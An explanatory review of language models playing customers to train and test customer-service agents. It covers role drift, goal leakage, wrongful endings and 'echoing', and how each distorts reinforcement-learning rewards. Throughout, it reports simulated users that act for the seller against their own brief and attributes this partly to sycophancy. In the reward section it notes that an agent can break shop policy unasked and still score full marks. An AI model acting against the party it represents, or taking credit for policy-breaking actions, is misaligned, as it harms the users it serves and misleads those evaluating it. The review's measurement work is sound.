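# Role drift and goal leakage when language models play users

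## How a language model plays a user, and three ways it fails

Many firms now use agents for customer service. These are language models that talk to customers and can call software functions ("tools") to look up an order or issue a refund. Developers have to train and test these agents on conversations, and they often instruct another language model to play the customer. This simulated user works from a brief that specifies who the customer is, what they want, what they know and how they behave. The agent never sees the brief, so it has to ask for the information it needs.

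This arrangement works only while the second model stays in its role as the user, and often it doesn't. Researchers have documented simulated users that start behaving like the assistant or the shop (role drift), reveal the brief before the agent asks for it (goal leakage), and stop too soon or continue after the matter is settled (wrongful ending). The effect on the agent depends on whether the failure changes the score the agent learns from. The following example traces one task from start to finish to show this.

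### One customer, one order

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, is a set of test tasks whose pattern much later work copies. It has two fictional businesses, an airline and a shop. The shop's database holds 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The shop also has 115 tasks and 15 tools, seven of which change the database.

In one of those tasks, the customer is Mei Davis, zip code 80217. According to her instructions, she wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions, and she should mention the two requests together. If the shop can do only one, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. She is in debt, sad today, and very brief.

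The model that plays Mei (a version of GPT-4 in the original) receives this text as its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. It also receives some general rules. *LOGIGEN* (2026), a work on generating tasks of this kind, prints an adapted version, which tells the simulated user to write one line at a time, give only the information that the current step requires, paraphrase the brief, and say it doesn't know when the brief doesn't give the answer. In September 2026, *τ^τ-Bench* still had its simulated customers wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it.

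Mei opens with her two requests. The agent asks who she is, looks up her account and finds the order. The shop's policy, which the agent also has, lets a customer return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so Mei cannot do both. The agent calculates the two sums, $54.04 for the return and $41.64 for the exchange, and asks her to choose. Mei sees the agent's messages but none of its tool calls. She picks the return, and the agent calls the return tool. Mei then ends the episode by emitting the stop signal, which in τ-bench is the word STOP between hash marks.

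A program then computes the reward as the product of two checks, each worth 1 or 0. One compares the final database with the single correct outcome that the researchers worked out in advance. The other searches the agent's messages for the required information, here the strings "54.04" and "41.64". An agent that exchanges the chair gets 0, however courteous it is to Mei. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can also break the policy and still get 1, for example by issuing the return without asking Mei to confirm it. Neither check examines how the simulated user behaved.

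### Why a model and not a person

People could play Mei Davis, but *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024), a test of tool use from Apple, calls live evaluation with humans costly and time-consuming. Yao and colleagues ran over 4,600 conversations while checking the briefs for ambiguity, more than 40 for each of the shop's 115 tasks. Reusing old transcripts costs less, but a recorded customer cannot answer a question that the original clerk never asked.

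Repeatability matters as much as cost. A developer can run the same brief against the same database repeatedly, and only the wording changes, because both models pick their words partly at random. A volunteer who has played Mei eight times may no longer play her in quite the same way. Yao and colleagues used this repeatability to measure how often an agent succeeds on every one of several attempts at the same task. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the shop's tasks on a single try, but the chance that it would solve a task on all eight attempts was only about 25%.

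Simulated users are older than large language models. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites forerunners from 1997 onwards. In the agenda-based design that Schatzmann and colleagues published in 2007, the program held a goal, such as finding a cheap Chinese restaurant in the centre of town, and a stack of things it still had to communicate. When the dialogue system spoke, rules added items to the stack or removed them, and the simulator took its next move from the top. These moves were symbols ("inform: food = Chinese"), not free text. The method took labour and produced stiff dialogue, but the simulator could hardly drift into the assistant's role, because it had no moves for that role. According to *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one general language model can now simulate users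 in many domains, and a developer can get rich conversation from a prompt without first collecting large amounts of user data. However, the developer has less control, because what used to be a rule in the program is now an instruction that the model may or may not follow.

### How the reward trains the agent

A test only records the score, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to train the agent. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal weights so that the agent becomes more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts and less likely to repeat what it did in low-scoring ones. Researchers call one complete attempt, with every turn of both parties, a rollout. In the basic set-up, training changes only the agent, and the simulated user is part of the environment, like the database.

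A bare 1 says little if the task was easy. The training algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) therefore runs the same task several times and grades on a curve. For rollout i, with reward r_i, the group-relative advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the agent's words and tool calls in that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

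Suppose the agent attempts Mei's task four times. It returns the bottle in two attempts and wrongly exchanges the furniture in the other two. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Now suppose the simulated user ends one of the good conversations just before the agent can issue the return. The rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages become about +1.73 for the remaining success and −0.58 for each of the other three. The agent behaved equally well in two of the four attempts, but the algorithm reinforces one and discourages the other.

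If all four rewards are equal, however, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. So under this formula, a user fault that makes every attempt fail, or makes the task so easy that every attempt succeeds, wastes computing time but doesn't teach a bad habit. A fault does damage when it affects only some attempts, or when it changes which kind of behaviour earns a reward of 1.

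### The three faults

The exchanges that follow are invented, but they keep to Mei's brief.

The agent has told Mei that only one of her requests is possible and has named both sums. Mei should now choose, but the simulated user writes, "I understand how frustrating that must be. I'd be happy to process the return for you. Which card should I refund?" This is **role drift**, in which the simulated user stops acting as the user and takes on the behaviour or interests of the assistant or another party. In a subtler case, Mei may still talk like a customer but begin, despite her debts, to recommend the shop's more expensive chair. The agent's reward is 0 if it waits for a decision that never comes, but may well be 1 if it goes ahead with the return unasked. Lu and colleagues observed in 2024 that an agent could derail a simulated user that had only a single system prompt to keep it to its instructions.

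**Goal leakage**, or premature disclosure, means that the simulated user reveals parts of its private brief before the agent has asked for them. Mei might open with, "I want to return a bottle and swap a pet bed and a chair for the cheapest ones. If you can only do one, do whichever saves me more, and tell me both amounts." The first sentence is fine, since her brief has her mention the two requests together. The second gives away her fallback, which she should reveal only after the agent has checked the policy and offered her the choice. The agent can now skip that exchange, and the database check still returns 1. Some tests measure whether the agent asks for missing information, which they can't do if the user volunteers it. The user's prompt in *When and What to Ask* (2026), a paper on this skill, lists facts that the user "must only reveal if the assistant explicitly asks for them".

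A **wrongful ending** occurs when the simulated user ends the episode too early or continues after its goal is settled. In the first case, the agent asks, "Shall I refund the bottle to your credit card?" Mei answers, "Yes, thanks," and adds the stop signal. The episode closes before the return tool has run, so the database is unchanged and the agent scores 0 despite making no mistake. In the second case, Mei stays to request a further change that her brief does not contain. If the agent obliges, the final database no longer matches the correct one. Developers have written prompts to prevent wrongful endings. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a language model of that name, includes an amended user prompt for τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, meant to "avoid failures caused by premature user termination". *InfoPO* (2026), on training agents to seek information, tells the simulated user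 not to end the conversation until it has expressed all its requirements and the agent has completed every task.

Two other faults are easy to confuse with these. If the agent asks for an order number, which Mei's brief does not contain, she should say that she does not remember it. A simulated user that makes up a plausible number is **inventing facts**, whereas goal leakage reveals true information too early. If the agent asks for her zip code and Mei claims not to know it when she does, she is **withholding requested information**, the opposite of leakage. A developer who tries too hard to prevent leakage may well cause more withholding.

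Lu and colleagues counted some of these errors by hand in 1,032 conversations, with GPT-4o in both roles. When the user's prompt contained only its goal, the user invented something in 12.4% of conversations and disobeyed its instructions in 6.2%. Adding some example dialogues and a statement of what the user does and does not know reduced disobedience to 0.77%, but invention only to 6.97%. The total error rate stayed close to 8% with three different agents, so they conclude that the errors should not affect the comparison between agents. That is reasonable, but the same error rate may not affect all agents equally, since one agent may recover from a false order number that causes another to fail. In training, the comparison is between attempts by the same agent, and the user's errors can affect one attempt in a group and not the others.

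Shim and colleagues supplemented the prompt with a system that splits the user's goal into pieces and tracks which ones the user has conveyed. If the user tries to end the conversation early, the system makes sure the remaining pieces are delivered. A separate check keeps the conversation from ending while the agent still has an action to carry out or a confirmation to obtain.

### Following the brief and resembling a person

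Yao and colleagues knew that their simulated user had limits, some of which came from the briefs. If a brief does not specify a payment method, the model may name a different one in each run, and the final database then varies for reasons unrelated to the agent. To prevent this, they ran each task, read the conversation and rewrote the brief until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. Rewriting helps less when the brief is clear but the model fails to act on it. In one of their examples, the simulated user approves a lamp without checking its features. If such a lamp is the wrong one, the failure counts entirely against the agent, although a more attentive customer would have given it the chance to correct the mistake.

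The case is a failure of **fidelity to the brief**, which is how exactly the simulated user follows its private instructions. It need not be a failure of **realism**, which is how closely the simulated user behaves like real people, because plenty of real customers approve lamps without checking them. If Mei answers each question in one flawless sentence, never misremembers anything and leaves at exactly the right moment, she follows her brief perfectly but behaves like few real customers. She would be quite believable if she lost patience halfway and settled for the exchange, but that would ruin the task.

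Shim and colleagues tried to make simulated users both realistic and faithful to their brief. They argue that existing simulated users are too friendly to the agent, so they built users who request services the agent cannot provide, wander off the subject, lose their temper or send half-finished messages. These users must still convey everything in the brief. A model checks each finished conversation for this, and the researchers rerun those that fail. This keeps the users faithful to the brief, but it is harder to be sure that they are realistic. In one transcript, a customer booking a Cambridge hotel for seven people reproaches the agent three times for ignoring a question about golf.

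Faithfulness and realism also matter for different reasons. A simulated user that departs from its brief can make the reward wrong for that task, so that the agent is penalized for the simulated user's error or gets credit it did not earn. With a faithful but unrealistic user, the reward can be correct every time, but an agent that does well with Mei Davis may not do well with customers. Only a comparison with real people on the same tasks can show whether it does.

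## Assistant models tested in the user's role

Developers who need a simulated user usually prompt an assistant model, such as GPT-4o, to play the customer. That model has already been trained extensively to answer questions and solve other people's problems. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft Research study, measured how often this training overrides the prompt. It tested four assistant models in the user's role, along with three user language models, which are trained on the human side of real conversations to write as users do. The agent in these conversations could only talk and had no tools or database.

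### The role, intent and ending tests

In the role test, the agent asks the user to answer the user's own question. The researchers took 2,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, a public set of questions about everyday knowledge, and used each as the user's first message. One asks for the nickname of the monster that Beauty loved, with "beast", "ugly", "ugliness" and "satellite" among the choices. GPT-4o wrote the agent's reply, which says the agent isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. The model under test then wrote the user's next message. If this message contained one or two of the choices, the researchers counted it as an attempt to answer, and so as a lapse from the role. They did not count messages that named all the choices, because these turned out to repeat the question.

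GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in 38.85% of cases. In the rest, it answered the question it had just asked. UserLM-8b, the larger of two user language models that the study introduces, stayed in the role in 93.95% of cases.

In the intent test, the agent changes the subject. The user asks one of 2,000 open questions from NaturalQuestions, another public set. For example, when the user asks who sang the song "I'm a Nut", the agent says it doesn't know and suggests looking into unusual musical instruments. GPT-4o also acts as the judge of whether the user's next message repeats the question or takes up the suggestion. As a user, GPT-4o repeated its question in 70.95% of cases, compared with 94.65% for UserLM-8b. Naous and colleagues suspect that the difference is due to sycophancy, the tendency of assistant models to please whoever they are talking to.

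The ending test uses PRISM, a public collection of 8,011 conversations between people and chatbots. At each point in a real conversation, the model either continues or emits the stop signal, and the researchers check whether the real user stopped there. They report an F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the model's stops that match a real stop, and recall is the share of real stops that the model catches:

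F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o-mini had high precision but very low recall in deciding when to end a conversation, and its F1 score was roughly 15 out of 100. A model with 90% precision and 8% recall would score about the same. GPT-4o almost never ended the conversation and scored 1.38, while UserLM-8b scored 63.54.

| Simulated user | Role kept (%) | Intent kept (%) | Endings (F1) |
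|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.85 | 70.95 | 1.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 80.20 | 88.70 | 15.31 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 63.25 | 78.05 | 3.51 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 77.55 | 54.95 | 3.47 |
| USP-8b | 98.05 | 97.55 | 21.31 |
| UserLM-8b | 93.95 | 94.65 | 63.54 |

Wang and colleagues trained USP-8b, an earlier user language model, on 94,874 conversations from a different collection. It is better than UserLM-8b at keeping to its role and intent, but much worse at ending conversations.

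The assistant models failed even with a careful prompt. Naous and colleagues told them to spread information over several messages, keep messages short and make occasional typing errors, and chose the best of several prompts. However, all four assistant models date from 2024. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested a later model, GPT-5.6-Sol, which conveyed its task accurately, although automatic detectors classified it as a real user in only 10.2% of conversations.

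The role and intent tests also have no human score for comparison. Someone who asks a quiz question and hears "could you just tell me?" might well reply "isn't it beast?", and the role test would count that as a lapse. People probably don't do this three times out of five, since the models trained on human messages hardly ever do. Still, 100% may not be the right target for a realistic user.

The ending test compares simulated users with real ones, so it measures realism rather than fidelity to the brief. Real users stop when they have what they came for, but also when they get bored or give up. A simulated customer whose brief is to return a water bottle has to stay until the agent has processed the return. The comparison is also somewhat unequal, because UserLM-8b was trained on examples of where real users stopped, while the researchers only told the assistant models to stop once their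 intent seemed fulfilled.

### What a lapse would do to the reward

Naous and colleagues did not train an agent against these users, but the group-relative advantage shows what could happen. Suppose an agent attempts the same question four times. It works on the problem in two attempts and solves it once. In the other two, it claims not to know and asks the user, who answers correctly once and refuses once. If the reward depends only on whether the right answer appears in the conversation, the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. The algorithm therefore reinforces getting the answer from the user as strongly as solving the problem. If the user never answers, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The agent's own solution then gets an advantage of +1.73, and both attempts that ask the user get −0.58.

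This harm is smaller in a task like that of Mei Davis, the shop customer with the water bottle. The agent needs facts that are only in the shop's database, which the simulated user can't see, so a user who slips into the assistant's role can at most make something up. But many agents do maths, write code or answer general questions, and in those tasks the model playing the user may know the answer as well as the agent does.

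If Mei instead gives in to the agent's suggestion and accepts another product that her brief doesn't mention, the agent fails the database check and scores 0. Training would then discourage agents from making offers that a customer with a firm purpose would have declined.

### Do better assistants make worse users?

In their abstract, Naous and colleagues report the "surprising finding" that better assistants make worse simulated users. Their direct evidence is two comparisons, Llama 3.2 1B against Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini against GPT-4o. They used six measures: the three above, the variety of the opening messages, how little the simulated user copies the wording of its intent, and how human the AI detector Pangram rates its text. According to their text, the larger Llama does better on one of the six and GPT-4o on two.

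In the paper's own results table, however, the larger model does better on three of the six measures in both pairs. Llama 3 8B is ahead by 23 percentage points on intent, and slightly ahead on endings (3.51 against 3.47) and on the detector's score (0.20 against 0.14). GPT-4o is ahead on variety, on avoiding copied wording and on the detector's score (3.31 against 0.04). The published counts, one for Llama 3 8B and two for GPT-4o, are correct if one ignores the larger models' gains on endings and on the detector's score, where nearly all the assistant models are close to zero. But then one should also ignore the larger Llama's loss on variety, which is 81.31 against 81.36.

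The general claim therefore has little evidence behind it. A narrower claim about role drift has more support, because the larger model kept the role less often in both pairs, by 14 points for Llama and by 41 for GPT-4o. On intent, the two pairs had opposite results. A larger model is also more likely to know the answer to a quiz question, which may partly explain why it offers one.

The models in a pair differ in more than size, since the small Llama comes from a later release than the large one. Naous and colleagues also find that Llama 3 8B Instruct predicts real users' messages worse than the smaller Llama does. On PRISM, its perplexity is 36.29, against 20.80 for the smaller model (lower perplexity means better prediction). But on WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that also supplied the study's training data, the larger Llama already does worse before any assistant training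 (48.13 against 29.09), so assistant training can't have caused that part of the gap.

### Training a model on the user's side

UserLM-8b was trained on ordinary chat data with the user and assistant roles swapped. Naous and colleagues started with WildChat's 478,498 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. Many were near-duplicates, with as many as 81,196 coming from one prompt template, and 384,336 remained after cleaning. GPT-4o then summarized in one sentence what the user wanted in each conversation, for example recommendations of places to see in Algeria.

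The summary of the user's intent is deliberately vague. A developer needs some stated intent to direct the simulated user towards a task, but a model given every detail would merely repeat it. A conversation with K user messages becomes K + 1 training examples. In the first K, the model learns to predict the user's next message from the intent and the conversation so far, and in the last it learns to emit the stop signal after the agent's final reply. The 343,951 training conversations gave slightly over a million examples. Training started from the base version of Llama 3 8B, which had learned to continue text but had no assistant training, and took 227 hours on four graphics cards.

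The resulting model writes much more like a person. Its opening messages average 80 on Pangram's score for being human, compared with 90 for real users and 3 for GPT-4o. The model's perplexity on PRISM is 7.42, compared with 30.16 for USP-8b.

It was still hard to use. When the researchers wanted it to hold whole conversations about maths and programming problems, they found its unfiltered messages unsatisfactory and added four guardrails:

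- It could not begin a message with "I", "You" or "Here", because too many messages did.
- It could not emit the stop signal at all.
- The researchers discarded messages of more than 25 words or fewer than three and had the model try again. Longer ones tended to give away the whole problem at once.
- They also discarded any message that repeated an earlier one, or the intent, word for word.

The model with by far the best score on endings ran with its ability to end conversations switched off. The score and the setting can be compatible, because WildChat users often leave early and a model that imitates them may leave before it has explained the task, which would be a mistake in an experiment on long conversations. In the model card for UserLM-8b, Microsoft recommends that other researchers adopt and adapt all four guardrails, and warns that the model can occasionally leave its role or add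 its own requirements.

Naous and colleagues ran 65 tasks ten times each, with the guardrails on and GPT-4o as the agent. The agent solved 74.6% when another GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. They consider the lower figure the more realistic estimate of how the agent would do with people.

The separate results for maths and programming make that reading doubtful. Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary for the answer. The GPT-4o user conveyed 97.1% of these pieces and UserLM-8b only 76.5%, and the agent's score fell from 85% to 46%. On the programming tasks the two users conveyed nearly the same share (79.1% and 76.6%), and the score fell only from 70% to 63%. UserLM-8b also introduced demands that were not in the task in 43.8% of conversations, against 1.1% for GPT-4o. Some of these were harmless, such as a name for the function, but others restricted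 how the agent could write the code. Much of the fall may therefore have occurred because the agent never received the whole problem. Real users forget things too, but an agent in training would get 0 for some conversations in which it could not succeed, and a positive advantage for others only because the user happened to mention every number.

Gul and colleagues, who include two members of the original team, now describe UserLM-8b as natural but meandering, and show it ending a conversation before it has conveyed the whole task. Their successor, UserLM-2.0, adds reinforcement learning for the simulated user itself. The reward is

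quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality is 0 if the user copies its intent, repeats an earlier message or switches to the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise, so a single lapse reduces the whole reward to 0. Coverage is the share of the task's parts that the user has conveyed. Naturalness is 1 if a separate model classifies the conversation as real. Termination adds 0.2 for stopping once the user has conveyed everything and subtracts 0.2 for stopping earlier.

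Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if the user keeps to these quality rules, ends the conversation, conveys at least 80% of the task and passes as human with at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier user language model. The termination rule depends on what the user has said, regardless of what the agent has done. That suits a chat about an essay or a piece of code, but Mei could convey everything, approve the refund and leave before the agent had issued it.

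### A direction for the user inside the model

The tests show that assistant models slip out of the user's role, but not what happens inside the model. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, 2026) examined activations, the lists of numbers a language model computes for each token at each layer. Other researchers had already found that some character traits correspond to directions in the space of activations. For instance, adding a certain list of numbers to the activations makes a model more flattering. Jeong and colleagues looked for a direction that corresponds to being the user.

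They drew 720 real dialogues from a public collection, 30 for each of 24 kinds of conversation. Qwen 3.5 9B, an assistant model with public weights, read each dialogue and wrote a short reflection on it as the user, then another as the assistant. It did so under three different wordings of the instruction, and a second model threw out reflections that did not fit the role. The researchers recorded the activations at the first token of each reflection, subtracted the assistant's from the user's and averaged the differences:

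v = average over dialogues of (h_user − h_assistant)

Both reflections concern the same dialogue, so the topic largely cancels out and the difference in role remains. This average is the role vector. To steer the model, the researchers add the vector to the activations h at one layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + α · ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector, so α = 0.3 means the added vector is 30% as long as the activation. Larger values of α degraded the text.

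Steering clearly made Qwen's writing style more like a user's. The researchers gave Qwen 100 goals, such as assembling flat-pack furniture, and had it write a request for each without telling it to sound like a user. A judge model scored the requests from 1 to 5 for how short, informal and sparing with information they were. At the most responsive layers, steering raised the average from about 1.5 to about 3.5. Steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 1.05 and produced long, orderly requests that listed every step of the assembly. Thirty human raters also scored the steered requests as more user-like. However, part of the change is simple copying, because the requests reuse more of the goal's wording as steering gets stronger.

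Steering affected the decision to leave in a less useful way. Simulated users who never give up let an agent succeed in conversations that a real customer would have abandoned, so Jeong and colleagues tested whether steering would make the model more willing to quit. They took 735 real conversations that each ended after eight exchanges and had Qwen judge after every exchange whether the user would continue or disengage.

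| Strength of steering (α) | Predicted to disengage (%) | Exact turn (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 52.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.2 | 55.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.3 | 66.8 | 4.4 |

The researchers conclude that steering affects whether the simulated user disengages more than it affects when. The figures can be read more harshly, because the whole increase of 18 points consists of simulated users who leave too early. Every real user in the set stayed for eight exchanges, and the share of exact predictions at the strongest setting is the same as without steering. At that setting, about 15% of conversations stop after the first exchange.

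Steering also doesn't make the model better at telling failed conversations from successful ones. In conversations that actually ended because the agent had failed in some way, predicted departures rose from 51.8% to 68.5%. In those that ended with the user satisfied, they more than doubled, from 27% to 56%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with departures rising from 15.3% to 52.7% while exact predictions never exceeded 2.6%. If a developer steered a simulated user this way during training, the user would no longer stay too long, but it would often leave when the agent was competent.

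Steering can also make a simulated user less like the individual it is meant to represent. In simulated maths lessons, 57.2% of the student's messages expressed doubt and 24.7% contained a mistake at the strongest setting, compared with 33.7% and 9.7% for real students. When the prompt described a particular student's writing style, steering reduced similarity to that student from 3.49 to 3.20 on a five-point scale. Steering a model towards generic user behaviour could make Mei as terse as her brief requires, but it might also erase her other traits.

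The experiment provides limited evidence about causes. It shows that researchers can locate these models' representation of the user's role, and that changing this representation changes how the model writes. The role vector also points modestly away from most of the 20 assistant-like traits checked, such as cooperative and accommodating. Activation along it weakens as a conversation goes on, which fits with drift that grows over time. But all the models in the study had already been through assistant training, and finding out whether that training causes the problem requires comparing a model before and after it.

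### Starting before the assistant training

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, made that comparison with seven pairs of models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each pair being a base model and the same model after assistant training. Kang and colleagues argue that a base model has learned to continue text by many different people, so it can take on whichever speaker the conversation so far suggests. Assistant training then teaches the model one consistent voice and a habit of obeying instructions, which are useful in an agent but unhelpful in a simulated user.

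The models continued real conversations from the human side, and a measure called MAUVE compared their messages with what people had written. MAUVE runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model's messages cover the same range as the human ones, so a model can't score well by repeating one convincing style. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit discussions and on two collections of chatbot conversations, and the assistant versions scored markedly lower. All three collections are public, and the base models may have been pretrained on parts of them, which would inflate their scores.

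One of their experiments bears directly on goal leakage. In a travel-planning task, the user has a private list of preferences, and the agent opens by asking how they are today. The human in the data replies that he is fine, and the base model generates a similar reply. The assistant model gives a reply that it is good, is in town for the day, and would like COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating, although the agent has not asked about restaurants. Across the model families, the assistant models expressed on average between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, the base models between 0.9 and 1.2, and people 0.9. Kang and colleagues point out that the gap is somewhat inflated because assistant models copy the wording of their list while base models paraphrase it, and the model used to count preferences detects copied wording more easily.

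Base models sometimes drift into unrelated text, and over a long conversation they may lose track of the user's goal. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a tandem, in which a base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant model picks one but cannot change it. On a set of booking conversations, they compared how closely sequences of three conversational moves, such as requesting and informing, matched those of people. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the tandem scored 0.28, the larger base models about 0.33, and their assistant versions between 0.32 and 0.39. The tandem was clearly the best of these, but base models alone had only a small advantage over their assistant versions, and none in one of the three pairs.

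The results in *Flipping the Dialogue* complicate the case for base models. Without further training, Llama 3 8B in its base form was worse at predicting users' messages than the assistant version, with a perplexity on WildChat of 48.13 against 21.40. The two studies presented the conversations to the models differently, which may account for the disagreement. More telling is a comparison that Naous and colleagues made after training on user messages. They trained one version of UserLM-8b from the base model and one from the assistant model:

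| Starting point | Role kept (%) | Intent kept (%) | Endings (F1) | Human-like text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 93.95 | 94.65 | 63.54 | 80.21 |
| Assistant model | 95.45 | 97.75 | 56.96 | 56.54 |

The version that began as an assistant keeps its role and its intent slightly better, but it sounds less human and is less accurate about when to stop. So assistant training has a lasting effect on style, though training a model to play users removes most of the role drift whether it began as a base model or an assistant. Gul and colleagues began with an assistant version of Llama for UserLM-2.0. Naous and colleagues did not run the role test on a base model without user training, so it is unclear from their figures whether a base model alone would resist the request to answer its own question.

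Assistant training is the most likely main cause of role drift. Models with this training often slip out of the user's role by helping and agreeing, and further training on human messages nearly eliminates these lapses. For developers, this further training seems a better remedy than avoiding assistant models.

### Telling the model to stay on its side

Most developers write a stricter prompt instead of training a simulated user. *ISE* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such instruction, called a perspective lock. ISE is a method for producing training conversations, with real commands and error messages, for agents that operate a computer. The lock tells the simulated user to provide information and never request it, since assistant models tend to start asking the other party what it needs. The same prompt has the user move the task forward one step at a time and react to what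 the agent reports about each command.

Luo and colleagues then searched 202,997 user messages for 23 phrases typical of assistants, such as "I'd be happy to". They found the phrases in only 40 messages (0.02%) and take this as evidence that the lock works.

The number is reassuring about those phrases but is weak evidence of the lock's effect, because the researchers did not test how often the same simulated user would produce them without it. They also searched only the conversations they had kept, which were those where the simulated user declared the task complete within a limit on turns, so they would have missed any drift that made a conversation stall. The finished collection holds 23,132 conversations from about 50,000 starting tasks.

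A list of phrases also misses the lapse that the role test catches. A user who replies "it's beast" when the agent claims not to know has taken over the agent's job without using any stock polite phrase. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the lock depends on how well the underlying model follows instructions. GPT-4o was also told to act as a user, yet it answered its own question three times out of five.

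## Customers who start talking like sellers

A model playing a customer often deals with a business whose interests conflict with the customer's, and it may begin to speak for the business. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), a study from Salesforce AI Research, measured how often this happens. It defines **echoing** as role drift in which a model abandons its assigned identity and adopts the language or interests of the party it is talking to.

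### A hotel room for $160

In each conversation, one language model plays the customer and another plays the seller. Three scenarios are deals for hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, and in the fourth a patient consults a doctor. Each model has its own tools and a private brief that contains its identity, its instructions, and a score to maximize, with the rules for earning it. The only other information it receives is the other party's messages. The researchers paired 22 customer variants with three sellers, and the 66 configurations produced more than 2,500 conversations. The customer variants used models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta at several levels of reasoning effort.

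The hotel customer wants a king bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150 a night. It gains a point for every dollar below that limit and loses one for every dollar above it. Late checkout is a luxury worth three points.

In one transcript, Gemini-2.5-Flash plays the customer and GPT-4o plays the hotel. The hotel offers to add late checkout to Room 103 for $20, bringing the price to $160. The customer should refuse or bargain, but it replies that it has saved the offer for the hotel, lists what the hotel will be getting, and asks whether it can help with anything else or whether the hotel would like to finalize the booking. The hotel then confirms the room at $160. The customer never agreed to the upgrade, which lowered its score by 17 points under the printed scoring scheme. The customer had a tool for storing offers, so it probably had saved this one, but it reported this to the seller as if the seller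 were its client.

Other lapses have different consequences. In one conversation, a car dealer asks $35,500 for a car, plus $500 for a backup camera. The customer, now talking like a salesman, offers the dealer the same car with the camera for $35,000. The dealer accepts, so the customer saves $1,000. In another hotel conversation, the customer welcomes "Mr. Smith" to the hotel, but only after the booking has gone through, so the lapse doesn't affect the outcome.

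### Which models echo

GPT-4o judged whether either party in each finished conversation had echoed, which one, and in which message the echoing began. Across models, the rates ranged from 5% to 70%. Gemini-2.5-Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations in each of the three business domains, and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%. GPT-4o, a common choice for simulated users, echoed in 58% of conversations about car sales, 25% about hotel bookings and 17% about supply deals. Model size doesn't explain the differences, since the two Llama 3.1 models averaged 11.5% (8B) and 9.1% (70B), less than many larger models.

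The medical scenario produced less echoing. Only GPT-5 (2%), the Gemini models (15% to 18%) and Llama 3.1 8B (30%) echoed at all. The researchers suggest that a doctor's clear authority helps the patient stay in role. But Llama 3.1 8B echoed more than twice as often with a doctor as with a seller, so this explanation can't hold for every model.

Reasoning before each reply helped only slightly. Models that reasoned echoed in 32.8% of conversations on average, compared with 37.7% for those that did not, and the amount of reasoning made almost no difference (32.7% at low effort, 32.8% at medium and 32.9% at high). This may be because, in their reasoning traces, the models think about how to complete the deal and rarely check which side they are on. After a booking, one Gemini customer notes that it has the offer stored in its system and plans a polite goodbye, much as a clerk would.

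Customers echoed more than sellers in all three business domains. Shekkizhar and colleagues attribute this to assistant training, which mostly puts models in the service provider's position. The comparison is uneven because they chose three sellers they describe as low-echoing, while the customers included the worst models in the study. But GPT-4o was one of those sellers, and as a customer it echoed in more than half of the car deals, so the role itself seems to matter.

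### Clearer prompts and a role field

Shekkizhar and colleagues tried three versions of the customer's identity. The minimal one only names the role. The behavioural one adds that the customer needs a room and is looking for the best value within its limits. The third, called identity boundary, adds that the agent represents only the customer's interests and isn't responsible for the hotel's revenue or occupancy. None of them eliminated echoing. Gemini-2.5-Flash's echoing rate stayed between 64% and 73% with all three, and the OpenAI models had mixed results. The researchers conclude that the prompt isn't the root cause.

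Their own prompts make that conclusion less certain. They call the role "customer agent", which sounds a lot like "customer service agent". All three versions also share instructions that, in the hotel scenario, give the customer "flexibility in pricing and room assignments" and a commission, neither of which a guest has, though a hotel clerk might. The experiment therefore shows that a warning doesn't make up for a confusing brief, but it is weaker evidence that a clear brief would fail too.

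A structured response format worked better. Each reply had to contain a short description of the model's role, followed by the message, and the software passed only the message to the other party. Because a language model writes its text in order, it restated its role before writing each message. Echoing fell to 9% across 24 configurations with GPT and Claude Sonnet models. That figure excludes the Gemini models, which echoed the most, because they could not combine tools with this format. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 were already at 2% to 13% without the format, so most of the improvement must have come from other models. Still, the method takes little extra computation, and a developer could add it to a simulated user without showing the role description to the agent.

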